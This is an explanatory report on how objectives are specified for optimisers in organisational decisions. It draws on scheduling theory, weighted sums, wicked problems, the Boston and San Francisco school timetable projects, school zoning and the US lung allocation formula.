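# Stating objectives for open-ended organisational decisions

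## What an optimiser has to be told

An optimiser is any procedure, program or AI agent that searches for the best option according to a stated test. Airlines use optimisers to assign crews, hospitals to plan operating theatres, and factories to decide which machine does what and when. In each case, someone states the test before the search begins, usually as a formula. Whether organisations can also hand over larger decisions, such as which markets to enter or which services to close, depends a good deal on whether anyone can state the test for them.

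Factory scheduling is one of the easier cases. BenBassat (2024), chairman of a company that sells scheduling software, describes the job from the company's point of view in *The Practimum-Optimum™ Algorithm for Manufacturing Scheduling*. At the end of each week or month, the scheduler has a list of customer orders, each with a product, a quantity and a delivery date, and must assign every production step a machine and a time. By familiar standards, a good schedule gets orders out on time, keeps machines busy and wastes little material. The factory can combine these standards into one score, which a computer can then use to compare a great many schedules.

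A board of directors choosing a strategy doesn't start with a complete list of options. The directors may disagree about what the company is for, and some will find out what they want only when they see what is possible. In *Objectives, Constraints, and Alternatives*, a handbook chapter on using models to advise decision makers, Quade (1981) reports that decision makers seldom arrive with carefully worked-out objectives and sometimes name a means when they have an end in mind. For example, an official may ask where to put a new medical centre when the aim is better health care in the district. Several neighbourhood clinics might achieve more with the same resources, but an optimiser given the request as worded would only look for a good site for the centre.

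### The parts of the problem

Decision variables are the choices the optimiser can set, such as which machine in a factory runs each job and when the job starts. A plan sets a value for every decision variable. A constraint is a condition that a plan must meet, whatever its score. Some constraints are physical. In BenBassat's example, a machine 40 inches wide cannot cut a roll 60 inches wide. Others, such as working hours, are rules that people made and could change. An objective function is a formula that gives every possible plan a number. The best plan is the one with the highest number, or the lowest if the number represents a cost.

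Somebody has to decide which wishes go into the objective function and which become constraints. Quade explains that a planner may accept a little less of one objective to get more of another, but may not do this with a constraint. His chapter describes a programme that supplied blood to hospitals in the New York area. Its aim was to have blood available wherever and whenever a patient needed it, except that hospitals could postpone non-urgent uses if stocks ran low. Within that aim, the analysts looked for ways to throw away less expired blood and make fewer deliveries. In the first trial, the share of blood that expired fell from 20 to 4 per cent, and the average hospital's deliveries fell from 7.8 to 4.2 a week. Someone unfamiliar with hospitals could easily have written "always available" as a constraint, with no exception. Quade notes that this would have transformed both the analysis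 and its results.

The number in an objective function is often a proxy, a measurable quantity that the optimiser works on in place of what people want. A poor proxy can lead to the wrong plan. Quade gives an example from the strategist Albert Wohlstetter. A city that wants to do something about speeding can count the drivers it fines or the accidents on its roads. Hidden patrol cars probably lead to the most fines, but visible ones may well prevent more accidents.

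### One machine, three jobs

Even a small scheduling problem may have no best answer until someone picks the objective function. Suppose that one machine must do three jobs, which take 2, 4 and 6 hours, one at a time and without a break. The only decision is which of the six possible orders to use. The jobs finish at hours 2, 6 and 12 if they run from shortest to longest, and at hours 6, 10 and 12 if they run from longest to shortest.

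*Deterministic Machine Scheduling Problems*, a textbook chapter by Lawler, Lenstra and colleagues, lists ten criteria for judging a schedule. The most common is the makespan, the time at which the last job finishes. All six possible orders tie at 12 by this criterion, because the machine has twelve hours of work in any order. Another criterion is the sum of the completion times, which is 20 for the shortest-first order and 28 for the longest-first order.

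The gap arises because all three customers wait through the first job, two of them through the second and one through the third. The sum is therefore three times the length of the first job, plus twice the second, plus the third:

- shortest first: 3 × 2 + 2 × 4 + 6 = 20
- longest first: 3 × 6 + 2 × 4 + 2 = 28

Putting the short jobs first attaches the largest multiplier to the smallest number. The same rule minimises average completion time on several identical machines, a finding that Cho, Shmoys and Henderson (2022), in *SPT optimality (mostly) via linear programming*, count among the oldest results in scheduling theory. (SPT stands for "shortest processing time".)

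Other criteria from the same textbook list can reverse the ranking:

| Criterion (lower is better) | Shortest first | Longest first |
|---|---|---|
| Hour at which the last job finishes | 12 | 12 |
| Sum of completion times | 20 | 28 |
| Number of late jobs, if the 6-hour job is due at hour 6, the 4-hour job at hour 10 and the 2-hour job at hour 12 | 1 | 0 |
| Sum of completion times, with the 6-hour job counted five times | 68 | 52 |

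In the last row neither order is the best one. Running the 6-hour job, then the 2-hour job, then the 4-hour job gives 50.

The machine and the jobs are the same in every row. Which row matters depends on things outside the workshop: whether each customer collects separately or one lorry takes everything, whether the contracts set penalties for lateness, and whether one customer matters more than the others. The factor of five is a judgement about a customer, which the optimiser cannot work out from the job lengths.

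Telescopes are harder to schedule by formula than factories, though their constraints are about as clear. A target must be above the horizon and away from the moon, and the right instrument must be in place. But the aim is "scientific return", which *Scheduling as an optimisation problem*, a guide from the astrophysics institute in Potsdam (AIP), treats as unspecific. Standard optimisation needs the objective function in advance. The guide suggests that for science it may be better to work out first which schedules remain in contention and choose the final criterion afterwards. Planners for the Hubble Space Telescope made the long-term plan using constraints alone and optimised only the short-term schedules, which covered about a week each.

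### More than one attribute

An attribute is one measured respect in which options differ, such as cost or waiting time. An option is efficient, or Pareto-efficient, if every option that beats it on one attribute is worse on another. In *ParetoChat*, Ceyhan (2026), who works at the food delivery company Just Eat Takeaway, describes an interface in which a language model turns a manager's requests into settings for an optimiser. The paper gives an example with fourteen delivery plans. One plan costs 25,000 euros and has an average delivery time of 34 minutes. Another costs the same and takes 34.8 minutes, so it is not efficient and a manager can ignore it. But the manager cannot use efficiency to choose between a plan at 9,000 euros and 36 minutes and one at 14,000 euros and 35 minutes.

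A common way to settle such cases is a weighted sum, which scores an option by multiplying each attribute by its weight and adding the results. An attribute's weight sets how much a given change in it counts relative to changes in the others. The weights imply a trade-off rate, which is how much of one attribute the decision maker would give up for one more unit of another. If a minute has 5,000 times the weight of a euro, the trade-off rate is 5,000 euros a minute, the rate at which the two plans above tie.

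Ceyhan argues that managers find weights hard to state and interpret, partly because their meaning depends on units and scales. The fourteen plans show this. The user asks for a solution that balances cost and time equally. The program rescales each attribute so that its best value in the list becomes 0 and its worst becomes 1, then gives each a weight of 50 per cent. Costs in the list run from 5,000 to 101,000 euros and times from 30 to 50 minutes, so equal weights value each minute at 96,000 ÷ 20, or 4,800 euros. The result is the plan at 9,000 euros and 36 minutes.

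Removing the two most expensive plans, at 100,000 and 101,000 euros, shrinks the ranges to 20,000 euros and 16 minutes, and the implied rate falls to 1,250 euros a minute. Neither plan was close to being chosen. The same request for an equal balance now yields a plan at 6,000 euros and 38 minutes, although the user's wishes have not changed and nobody has mentioned a price for a minute.

Elicitation means obtaining weights or utilities by asking people questions or observing their choices. Quade is wary of the results because, in his experience, the weights largely reflect the analyst's judgement of what matters. The analyst's influence stays strong even when decision makers work out their own weights with an analyst's guidance.

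Better elicitation would still leave a gap in what weighted sums can do. Take three options with two attributes, where more is better on both: A = (10, 0), B = (0, 10) and C = (4, 4). C is efficient, since A is worse than C on the second attribute and B is worse on the first. Give the first attribute a weight of *w* and the second a weight of 1 − *w*, with *w* anywhere from 0 to 1. The scores are:

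- A: 10*w*
- B: 10(1 − *w*)
- C: 4*w* + 4(1 − *w*) = 4

The scores of A and B always add up to 10, so at least one of them scores 5 or more and beats C, which scores 4. A manager who would rather have some of both than all of one might well want C, but no adjustment of the weights would select it.

*An Extension of the Non-Inferior Set Estimation Algorithm for Many Objectives* (2017) proves the general result that if a mixture of other options beats an efficient option, no set of positive weights ranks that option first. Half of A and half of B would give (5, 5), which is better than C on both attributes. If an organisation can carry out the mixture, say by running A in half of its branches and B in the rest, it loses nothing by missing C. Many strategic options can't be divided like that, since a company cannot, for example, half complete a merger. The textbook *Multicriteria Optimization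 and Decision Making* (2024) warns that weighted sums tend towards extreme options, which makes them risky when nobody knows the shape of the efficient set beforehand. *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026) reports the same difficulty when engineers optimise the layout of material in a structure, where weighted sums miss some efficient designs whatever the weights.

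Other formulas can select C. One maximises the lower of the two attributes, which scores A and B at 0 and C at 4. A planner can also require at least 3 on the second attribute and then maximise the first. In some of the simulations with ParetoChat, Ceyhan uses a formula that adds up squared shortfalls from an ideal point, so that an improvement counts for more where performance is poor. With (10, 10) as the ideal and equal weights, the squared shortfalls total 100 each for A and B, and 72 for C. Somebody must therefore choose the form of the objective function as well as its weights.

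### What a utility function assumes

A utility function is an objective function that represents a decision maker's preferences by giving one option a higher number than another exactly when the decision maker prefers it. Such a function exists only if the preferences are complete and transitive. Preferences are complete if, for any two options, the decision maker either prefers one or is indifferent between them. They are transitive if a decision maker who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. For a finite list of options, these two conditions are enough to guarantee that a utility function exists. Completeness can fail when people face an unfamiliar choice, because they may have no ranking to report. This report returns to that possibility when it discusses experiments on stated preferences.

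A group can fail the second condition even when each of its members meets it. Suppose three directors have to choose among strategies A, B and C. Anna ranks them A, B, C; Ben ranks them B, C, A; and Carla ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The majority's preferences form a cycle, so no set of scores for the strategies can represent them. Quade cites the economist Kenneth Arrow's 1951 proof that, under a few reasonable assumptions, no general procedure can derive a group ranking from its members' rankings.

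Most organisational choices also have uncertain results. The usual method is to assign each possible outcome a utility, multiply it by the outcome's probability and add up the products to get the option's expected utility. The best option is the one with the highest expected utility. This method requires further conditions, which the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern set out in the 1940s. Continuity means that for any outcome ranked between a best and a worst, some gamble between those two is exactly as attractive as getting the middle outcome for certain. This rules out outcomes so good or so bad that no probability could make up for them. Independence means that someone who prefers A to B must also prefer a 30 per cent chance of A to a 30 per cent chance of B when the remaining 70 per cent brings the same result either way.

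These conditions give the numbers a meaning. Let a profit of 10 million have a utility of 1 and no profit a utility of 0. If a board is indifferent between 4 million for certain and a 60 per cent chance of 10 million, then 4 million has a utility of 0.6. The gamble is worth 6 million on average, so the board would give up 2 million in average profit to avoid the risk. A formula that counted only average profit would miss this aversion to risk. Building a utility function from a separate piece for each attribute requires additional independence conditions, which the nuclear waste site case uses.

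### Ill-structured and wicked problems

Everything so far presupposes a set of options and a set of attributes. Two well-known papers of 1973 deal with problems that come without them. Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, wrote as a researcher in artificial intelligence who wanted to know which problems were beyond its methods. Herbert Simon lists six marks of a well-structured problem:

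- There is a definite test for any proposed solution, and a mechanical way to apply it.
- The solver can represent the starting point, the goal and every state that may come up on the way.
- The solver can represent the moves that lead from one state to another.
- The solver can represent any knowledge about the problem that it may acquire.
- If the problem concerns the outside world, the solver's model predicts the effects of its actions with complete accuracy.
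- All of this takes only a practicable amount of computation and search.

An ill-structured problem is one whose goals, options or tests of success are not fixed before work begins. The schedule for three jobs has all six marks of a well-structured problem, provided that the job lengths are right and someone has chosen the criterion. But Simon mainly argues that there is no sharp boundary between the two kinds. Chess has fixed rules and, in principle, a best move in every position. In practice, players and programs cannot compute it, so they rely on rough evaluations and think again after each reply. Simon therefore regards chess as well structured over a single move but ill structured over a whole game. He even suggests that nearly all well-structured problems are ill-structured ones that people have formalised.

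People solve large problems by dividing them into parts that have more structure than the whole. Simon's example is the design of a house. The client mentions a budget and some needs, which are not enough to test whether a design is good. The architect divides the task into a floor plan and a structure, the structure into supports, roof, walls and utilities, and the utilities into plumbing, heating and electricity. The heating problem is then well defined: keep the rooms at 70 degrees when it is 5 below zero outside, given the rate at which the walls lose heat. The architect remembered or looked up those figures, which were not in the brief, on reaching that part of the work.

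In an organisation, departments play the role that memory plays for the architect. Simon quotes Sir Oswyn Murray's 1920s account of how the Royal Navy designed a battleship. The admirals described in general terms the speed, range, guns and armour they wanted, and the naval constructors drew up alternatives with sizes and costs. Some fourteen departments, including engineers, gunnery officers, and torpedo and signals specialists, then settled their own portions of the design. Each portion looked quite well structured, but the process as a whole met none of the six conditions.

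Simon admits that this way of working has drawbacks. The solution to one part can upset another, and the final design may fail a requirement that an earlier version met, without anyone noticing. The order of the work also affects the result, so an architect who begins with the facade ends up with a different house from one who begins with the rooms. The battleship departments found out late that they could not all have the best of everything, and they agreed compromises at round-table conferences. An optimiser could do much of the work inside a department, but to replace the conferences it would have to be told how much armour a knot of speed is worth.

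Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, who taught design and city planning at Berkeley, were far less hopeful in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973). They had in mind questions such as where to build a freeway or how to reduce street crime. They called these problems "wicked", in the sense of tricky or malignant, and contrasted them with the "tame" problems of science and engineering. They listed ten properties of wicked problems. Such a problem has no definitive formulation, because each way of stating it already points to a remedy. Someone who attributes poverty to a lack of skills, for example, has begun to propose better schooling. Each wicked problem is a symptom of another problem, and people can explain it in several ways with no decisive test between them. Nobody can list all the possible solutions. Solutions are better or worse, not true or false, and no rule tells the planner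 when to stop, so work ends when time, money or patience runs out. There is no final test of a solution, since its consequences continue for years. Every attempt counts, because a city can't easily undo a freeway it built as an experiment. Each wicked problem is essentially unique. Finally, the planner "has no right to be wrong", unlike a scientist whose hypothesis fails.

An optimisation model needs a set of possible solutions, some constraints and a measure of performance. Rittel and Webber call setting these up "the wicked part of the problem" and think it very likely matters more than the search that follows. They also see a political difficulty, because groups hold different values, so that one group's solution is another's problem, and no theory establishes whose ends should prevail.

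Both papers argue from examples and report no data on how often planners succeed. Rittel and Webber agree with Simon that much of the work lies in structuring the problem, but they differ over how far this can go. Their chess examples show that the disagreement is partly about scale. Rittel and Webber use forcing checkmate in five moves as a model tame problem, and losing a game does little harm. Simon considers the whole game, in which no player can take back a move. If chess can be tame over a few moves but ill structured over a whole game, a division into two kinds of problem is too coarse. Several of the ten properties are also matters of degree. For example, a bus company can try out a route for a month, but a city can't do that with a motorway.

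The political difficulty is harder to answer with Simon's argument. The architect has a client, and the battleship had a Board to approve it. Planners can divide a freeway decision into route, cost and noise, and each part may become manageable, but there may be nobody whom all sides accept as the judge of how many homes are worth losing for a faster journey. The Oosterschelde, a Dutch estuary, was such a case. According to Quade, people widely agreed that it needed protection from storm floods, but the level of protection and many other aims, some concerning the estuary's wildlife, remained open. The analysts set the measures out side by side, without combining them into a single score, and left the parties to judge.

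The cases that follow run from bus timetables to whole companies. Four questions help to place each of them:

- Can anyone list the options, or give a rule that generates them? The possible orders of three jobs are easy to write down, whereas the best strategy may be one that nobody has thought of.
- Do people know which attributes matter before they see the options, or do they discover some of them along the way, as the architect does?
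- Who sets the weights, and does that person or body have the authority to settle a dispute about them?
- Would anyone see a mistake, and could the organisation correct it? A late order shows up within days and the next schedule can allow for it. A badly placed freeway may take years to show its effects, and by then it is there to stay.

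## School buses and school start times in Boston and San Francisco

In 2017 Boston Public Schools worked with a team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to route its school buses, given each school's start time, and to choose the start times. The district adopted the team's bus routes that summer. It announced new start times in December and withdrew them within two weeks.

Routing buses and setting school start times are linked because a bus in Boston carries students for only one school at a time but can serve several schools in a morning if they start at different times. *From School Buses to Start Times* (Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin, 2019) reports that transport took more than 10 per cent of the district's billion-dollar budget.

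### Routing buses for fixed start times

Planners used to draw up the routes by hand for 125 public schools and over 80 private and charter schools. The work took ten people about two months, with overtime, according to *Optimized school bus routing helps school districts design better policies*, from INFORMS, the professional association for operations research. In April 2017 the district published its routing rules and students' approximate addresses and invited outsiders to design better routes. The MIT team won with a program that could route 25,000 students in 30 minutes.

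The task had a fairly clear objective function, the number of buses. The constraints included the seats and wheelchair spaces on each type of bus, the longest permitted walk to a stop and the longest permitted ride. The team called its method biobjective routing decomposition, or BiRD. It has four steps:

1. For each school, the program assigns every student to a permitted stop. It minimises the number of stops plus a weight times the total distance walked. A student who needs collecting at the door has only one permitted stop.
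2. The program builds trips for one school at a time. It starts a trip at a random stop and keeps inserting the stop that adds least time, until the bus is full or the ride too long. Many repetitions give a large pool of trips. The program then picks trips from the pool that cover every stop, minimising the number of trips plus a weight times the students' total riding time.
3. Each school now has several possible sets of routes, some with few buses and long rides, others with more buses and shorter rides. The program picks one set for every school simultaneously, looking for the combination that needs the fewest buses across the district.
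4. The program links the chosen trips into a day's work for each bus, taking morning and afternoon together.

A small example shows why the third step matters. Suppose school A starts at 7:30 and needs three trips, while school B starts at 8:30 and needs either two 60-minute trips or three 35-minute trips. Considered alone, B should have the two long trips. But a bus that reaches A at 7:30 can't unload, drive to B's first stop and still complete a 60-minute trip by 8:30, so the two schools need five buses in total. If B has the three short trips, each of A's buses has 25 minutes to unload and get to its first stop for B, so three buses can serve both schools.

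In experiments by Bertsimas and colleagues, BiRD did 20 per cent better when it could choose between two sets of routes for each school than when it took the best set for each school separately. In Simon's battleship example, the naval departments needed round-table conferences to settle conflicts between what was best for each part and what was best for the whole. A program could settle them in Boston because every school's routes used the same resource, buses.

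The program found a solution with 530 buses, compared with 650 in the manual plan. The district chose to start with a smaller cut of 50 buses, about 7 per cent of the fleet. This saved around 5 million dollars a year, and the average ride stayed at about 23 minutes.

According to the education news site K-12 Dive, the district had limited the walk to a bus stop to half a mile for every age group. Runs of the program showed that a shorter limit for younger students would cost very little, so the district changed its policy, and most students now walk no more than a fifth of a mile.

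### Choosing the start times

Boston's existing start times dated from 1990, when the district put its schools into three groups starting at 7:30, 8:30 and 9:30. The groups were supposed to swap times every five years, but the district never enforced this. By 2017 about 74 per cent of high school students started before 8:00, although the American Academy of Pediatrics advises that teenagers should not start before 8:30. Officials had trouble predicting how changes would affect the buses. INFORMS reports that moving a single school's start time in 2016 unexpectedly added more than a million dollars to costs.

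With three possible times for each of 125 schools, the number of possible timetables has 60 digits, far too many to work out bus routes for each. The MIT team therefore built a proxy for transport costs. If school *S* starts at time *t*(*S*), the score of a timetable, where lower is better, is

sum over schools of *c*(*S*, *t*(*S*)) + sum over pairs of schools of *c*(*S*, *t*(*S*), *S*′, *t*(*S*′)).

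The first sum covers effects that depend on one school's start time. For example, a high school's term can equal its number of students if it starts before 8:00 and zero otherwise. The second sum covers effects that depend on the start times of two schools together. It includes the transport proxy, which is low when a bus can serve one school and then the other without much idle time or empty driving. The team also used this sum to stop large neighbouring high schools from finishing at the same time, which could have caused dangerous crowding at public transport stops.

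The program starts with any timetable, picks a few schools at random and finds their best times while all the others stay fixed. It repeats this with new random groups until the timetable stops improving. In tests on artificial districts, moving one school at a time came close to the best timetable if the program ran several times from different starting points. When the team considered only transport in Boston, it found start times that needed just 450 buses.

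The district cared about more than buses, so someone had to say what else should count. One possible objective was to give families the start times they wanted. In a survey, families and staff tended to favour starts between 8:00 and 8:30, but they disagreed widely, even within a single school. Bertsimas and colleagues calculated that each extra point on a satisfaction score could require dozens more buses and cost tens of millions of dollars. They write that the resulting curve allowed the district to quantify such trade-offs for the first time.

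People agreed more readily about broad aims. From 2016 the district held consultations, which suggested four goals:

- have as many high school students as possible start after 8:00
- have as few elementary school students as possible finish after 4:00
- give priority to schools with many students who have special educational needs
- save money on transport and spend it in classrooms

The timetable was also supposed to be fair. The team combined the objectives in a weighted sum, with weights meant to express officials' priorities, and explored tens of thousands of trade-offs. They found that a timetable could have both fewer early starts for teenagers and fewer late finishes for young children at little or no extra cost.

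The proposed timetable would have cut the share of high school students starting before 8:00 from 74 to 6 per cent, and the share of elementary students finishing after 4:00 from 33 to 15 per cent. Arthur Delarue, a member of the team, was more modest, telling K-12 Dive that roughly three-quarters of high school students would have started at a suitable time. He may have been using a stricter test than 8:00. The 8:00 threshold is a proxy, set half an hour earlier than paediatricians advise. It gives full credit for moving a school from 7:55 to 8:05 but none for moving one from 8:05 to 8:30.

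### The protest in Boston

The timetable would have changed the start times of 85 per cent of schools, with a median change of one hour, according to *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies*, an article on the project in an INFORMS journal. Buses have to serve several schools in turn, so some schools must start early, and few of these could now be high schools.

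The economists Brian Jacob and Jonah Rockoff had recommended later high school starts partly because they considered the change less likely than other reforms to be "politically controversial". West (2022) quotes them in *Not So Apolitical, After All*, an editor's letter in Education Next prompted by the events in Boston. An online petition against the timetable gathered more than 8,000 signatures. A city councillor, Matt O'Malley, said he had not seen so many parents mobilise in his seven years in office. The superintendent, Tommy Chang, rescinded the plan within two weeks and left his post six months later.

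In a statement on the Boston Teachers Union website, parents and students working with the Boston Education Justice Alliance objected that some children would start as early as 7:15, that the process lacked transparency and that officials had "resorted to an MIT algorithm" for changes that would affect real families. They wrote that the new times would be inconvenient for some parents and a severe hardship for others. They acknowledged that most parents at meetings earlier in the year had supported later starts for high schools. But the consultations had produced agreement only on goals, and a parent could support later high school starts without accepting a 7:15 start for a younger child.

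Defenders of the plan replied that the old timetable was already unequal. Bertsimas and colleagues found that elementary school students in richer neighbourhoods tended to start later, with a correlation of 0.78 between a neighbourhood's household income and its students' average start time. Economically disadvantaged high school students were more likely than others to start before 7:30. Schools with more disadvantaged students also had lower response rates in the district's survey, which suggests that officials were hearing less from those families.

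These figures are a good reason to drop the old timetable, but a weaker reason to adopt this particular replacement. A plan can be fairer on average and still impose serious hardship on some poor families. An education justice group took part in the protest, so it does not seem to have been simply a defence of privilege.

None of the four goals measured how far a school's start time would move. The formula could have included this through a term for each school that grew with the gap between its old and new times. Bertsimas and colleagues similarly write that the district could add the families' concerns to the model as further objectives, but by then the families had seen the timetable. The consultations had not led anyone to add the size of the change to the list of goals.

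People involved have explained the failure in different ways. William Eger, who worked on the project for the district, told K-12 Dive that parents needed more engagement to understand the trade-offs. Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin (2026) say in *Let's Have a Conversation* that people felt excluded from the process; Sébastien Martin was on the Boston team. If Eger is right, a better explanation of the same plan might have worked. The parents' statement suggests that some of them wanted a different plan, or at least a say in what it was for. The plan lasted two weeks, which gives little evidence for choosing between these accounts.

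In December 2017 the School Committee had also unanimously approved a policy that future start times should optimise explicit, quantifiable objectives. The policy stayed in force after the timetable was dropped. It makes favours to well-connected schools easier to spot, because anyone can check a proposed timetable against the criteria. It didn't settle how much each criterion should count, and after the protest the district was still planning to adjust the weights and constraints. The Committee's right to decide was also in dispute. The mayor appoints its members, and West reports that the City Council held a hearing in December 2018 on whether to replace it with an elected body.

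Boston kept using optimisation for smaller decisions. In 2021 the district used a simplified model to compare plans for a summer programme for students with special needs, and to assign students to schools. In *Policy Analytics in Public School Operations*, Bertsimas and Delarue leave family preferences out of their model. They think a district is unlikely to carry out a purely optimised plan in full, and suggest using such a plan as a baseline for judging current policy.

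### Letting officials explore in San Francisco

In December 2020, San Francisco's school district asked Delarue for help with start times. A California law, Senate Bill 328, barred high schools from starting before 8:30 and middle schools from starting before 8:00, and the district had to comply by autumn 2022. Its 133 schools had as many as 18 different start times. Classes were online because of the pandemic, so the reopening planned for 2021 gave the district a chance to redo the schedule.

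Delarue, Lian and Martin (2026) describe the project in *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision*. Their approach, interactive optimisation, lets people look at plans, change what they ask for and look again, without fixing the objective function beforehand. Officials could not search for timetables themselves, and the researchers did not know what the district needed, so each group kept having to wait for the other. Using a simple mathematical model of this relationship, the researchers argue that making the groups less dependent on each other matters more than making either of them faster.

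According to an account published by UVA Darden, the business school where Delarue now teaches, the team replaced Boston's estimate of transport costs with a much simpler one, which cut the time needed to produce a timetable from 30 minutes to tens of seconds. The team generated a few thousand timetables that were "good enough", meaning they would not wreck the bus budget. Officials explored them in a Google spreadsheet, where they could tick boxes to impose constraints and see the best timetables that remained. They did not need to arrange a meeting with the researchers to find out, for example, whether certain schools could finish at the same time.

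By April 2021 the district had chosen a timetable with three start times: 7:50, 8:40 and 9:30. Only elementary schools could legally start at 7:50. The timetable took effect in August and saved nearly $5.5 million a year on buses. Many elementary schools near each other now finished at the same time, so their teachers could train together.

The district first asked for help in complying with the law, but its stated aims later grew. When the San Francisco Unified School District explained the changes to families (SFUSD, 2022), it gave three purposes: complying with the law, optimising bus routes and giving teachers common planning time. Some officials may have wanted common planning time all along and mentioned it only when they saw that a timetable could provide it. The difference matters little to an optimiser, because the first request left the aim out either way. The researchers told UVA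 Darden that the experts they worked with faced many competing objectives that were "not even well-defined, let alone prioritized".

### What the San Francisco results can show

The project shows that a large district can choose a timetable in this way, put it into practice and cut its transport costs. It is harder to tell whether families liked the result, or whether the project succeeded because of the interactive tools.

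The main evidence on families is a survey from spring 2022. INFORMS's *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025) gives the number surveyed as nearly 28,000 elementary school families and staff, a majority of whom approved of the changes. But a student's analysis of the survey, Georgia Tech's *Surprise?* (2023), has only 6,304 responses, so the larger figure is probably the number of people invited. Average satisfaction was 3.26 on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 is neutral. It depended heavily on whether families got the time they wanted:

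| Start time the family received | Average satisfaction (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| First choice | 4.09 |
| Second choice | 2.73 |
| Third choice | 1.84 |

Response rates ranged from under 10 per cent at some schools to almost 50 per cent at others. Reweighting the answers to match the district's population, by ethnicity or by school for example, moved the average by no more than 0.04. That is reassuring, but reweighting can't correct the results if contented parents were more or less likely to reply than others in the same group. The survey also went only to families and staff at elementary schools and at schools that run from kindergarten to eighth grade, so it excluded high school students, whose sleep was the reason for the law.

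The survey had no comparison group, so it doesn't show how satisfied families would have been with the old times or with a timetable drawn up by hand. Comparing San Francisco with Boston doesn't help much, because too much else differed. Boston's officials had to defend later high school starts as their own choice, while San Francisco's were following a state law, which in effect had turned the most important objective into a constraint. San Francisco's families were also already in a year of disrupted schooling when the times changed. A study could have compared San Francisco with other Californian districts that had to follow the same law but didn't use the tools.

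*Do Later School Start Times Help California Students?* (Sanganeria, 2026) reports on a working paper that links the law to more sleep, better mental health and higher test scores among students across the state. If those findings hold up, they support the goal of later starts, whichever method a district uses to reach it.

Drossman and colleagues tested one part of the interactive approach on a simplified version of the San Francisco problem, with ten schools and three start times, which gives 59,049 possible timetables. One language model played a principal, parent or other interested person with a hidden utility function. Another tried to find that person's best timetable with the help of an optimiser. Over nearly 3,500 conversations, the pair reached the best timetable 65 per cent of the time when they could talk back and forth, but only 17 per cent when they had a single exchange, even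 if the simulated person tried to put everything relevant into the first message.

This is good evidence that one message is a poor way to convey an objective. It doesn't show whether people form their objectives as they look at plans, because each simulated person had a complete utility function from the start. Real people who are still making up their minds might need the conversation more, or the first timetable they see might sway them.

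### Drawing school zones

San Francisco has also used interactive optimisation to redraw the areas within which families choose an elementary school. In December 2020 its Board of Education approved a system of zones, each containing several schools. The aims were diverse schools, short journeys and less uncertainty for families about where their children would go. The Board postponed decisions about the zone boundaries, which were the most contentious part.

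In *Optimization Meets Participation* (2025), Jeloudar, Lo and Mentzer describe working with the district on the boundaries. The people they consulted struggled to list every important constraint in advance. Some constraints depended on local geography, such as a highway or a hill that cut a zone in two, and people often noticed these only when they saw a map. The people consulted also found it much easier to set thresholds than weights. An official who can't say how much a shortage of school places matters relative to social balance may still be able to say that no zone should be short of places for more than 15 per cent of its students.

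The procedure starts with a set of thresholds that at least one map can meet. Participants gradually tighten the thresholds until the program can find no map that meets them, and keep the last map that did. Then they decide which threshold they are willing to loosen, and continue from there. In each round they see how much of one aim they must give up to improve another, without anyone having to name a trade-off rate. They can also use thresholds to find balanced options like C in the earlier example.

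District staff had 242 maps, based on 22 sets of thresholds, and cut them to 25. A staff member first checked every map by eye, because some maps that a local could see were unworkable had passed the program's measure of compactness. This check removed maps with impractical shapes or with zones split by highways, parks or hills. Staff then scored the rest for diversity, proximity and predictability, and kept only those in the top quarter overall and the top half on each aim.

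The choice among the remaining maps is still a matter of values. Jeloudar and colleagues simulated where students would go under several of the plans:

| | Present system | 6 zones | 18 zones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schools with a high concentration of poorer students | 12.6 | 11.9 | 14.7 |
| Students within half a mile of their school | 36.0% | 31.2% | 36.5% |
| Students given one of their top three choices | 87.9% | 80.4% | 74.9% |

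Large zones do better on diversity and small ones on distance, and both leave fewer families with a school they ranked highly. So far the detailed results reflect the preferences of district staff, although parent leaders and city agencies joined focus groups on what to measure. The researchers propose to collect other groups' preferences in the same way and combine them with standard voting methods. Voting on maps would bring back the problem of cycles from the example of Anna, Ben and Carla. The district has postponed the new zones until after the 2026–27 school year.

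## Setting the weights for allocating donor lungs

The people who drew San Francisco's school zones found thresholds easier to set than weights. But on 9 March 2023, the United States stopped using thresholds to sort patients for donor lungs and began ranking them by a weighted sum, the composite allocation score. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which makes the country's rules for sharing out donated organs, published the formula, the weights and its reasons for each of them.

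### From categories to one score

When a donor's lungs become available, a computer ranks the patients who could receive them. The first patient gets the offer, and if that patient's transplant team declines, it passes to the next. Until 2023 the computer placed patients in 36 categories according to their age, blood type and distance from the donor hospital. Within a category, it ranked patients aged 12 and over by the lung allocation score, a measure of medical priority from 0 to 100. The nearest distance zone ended 250 nautical miles from the donor hospital. Stewart, Wood and colleagues (2021) point out in *A revealed preference analysis to develop composite scores approximating lung allocation policy* that a very ill patient with a score of 90 at 251 miles could therefore rank behind a patient with a score of 30 inside the zone.

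The new system has no zones. It gives each patient a rating on every attribute and adds up the results:

score = sum over attributes of (weight × rating)

*Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs* (Miller and Alcorn, 2021), the briefing paper for the OPTN's Board, lists nine attributes under five goals. Ratings run from 0 to 100 per cent, so an attribute's weight is the most points it can contribute.

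| Goal | Attribute | Weight | How the rating works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical urgency | Expected days of life in the next year without a transplant | 25 | Rises faster and faster as the days run out |
| Survival after transplant | Expected days of life in the five years after a transplant | 25 | Rises in a straight line |
| Candidate biology | Blood type | 5 | Rises steeply with the share of donors who don't match |
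| | Antibodies against donor tissue | 5 | Same |
| | Height | 5 | Same |
| Patient access | Under 18 when registered | 20 | All or nothing |
| | Has donated an organ in the past | 5 | All or nothing |
| Placement efficiency | Cost of travel | 5 | Falls with distance |
| | Other drawbacks of distance | 5 | Falls with distance |

The OPTN's Lung Committee had to choose the shape of each rating scale as well as the weights. HRSA's *Guide to Calculating Lung Composite Allocation Score*, from the federal agency that oversees the OPTN, gives the rating for urgency as

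(25^(1 − *d*/365) − 1) ÷ 24,

where *d* is the expected number of days of life in the next year without a transplant. The curve reflects a judgement about fairness. A patient who can wait four days loses a quarter of the remaining chances with each day that passes, while a patient who can wait a hundred days loses one per cent. For survival after the transplant the committee chose a straight line, on the grounds that a day of life is worth the same whoever gets it.

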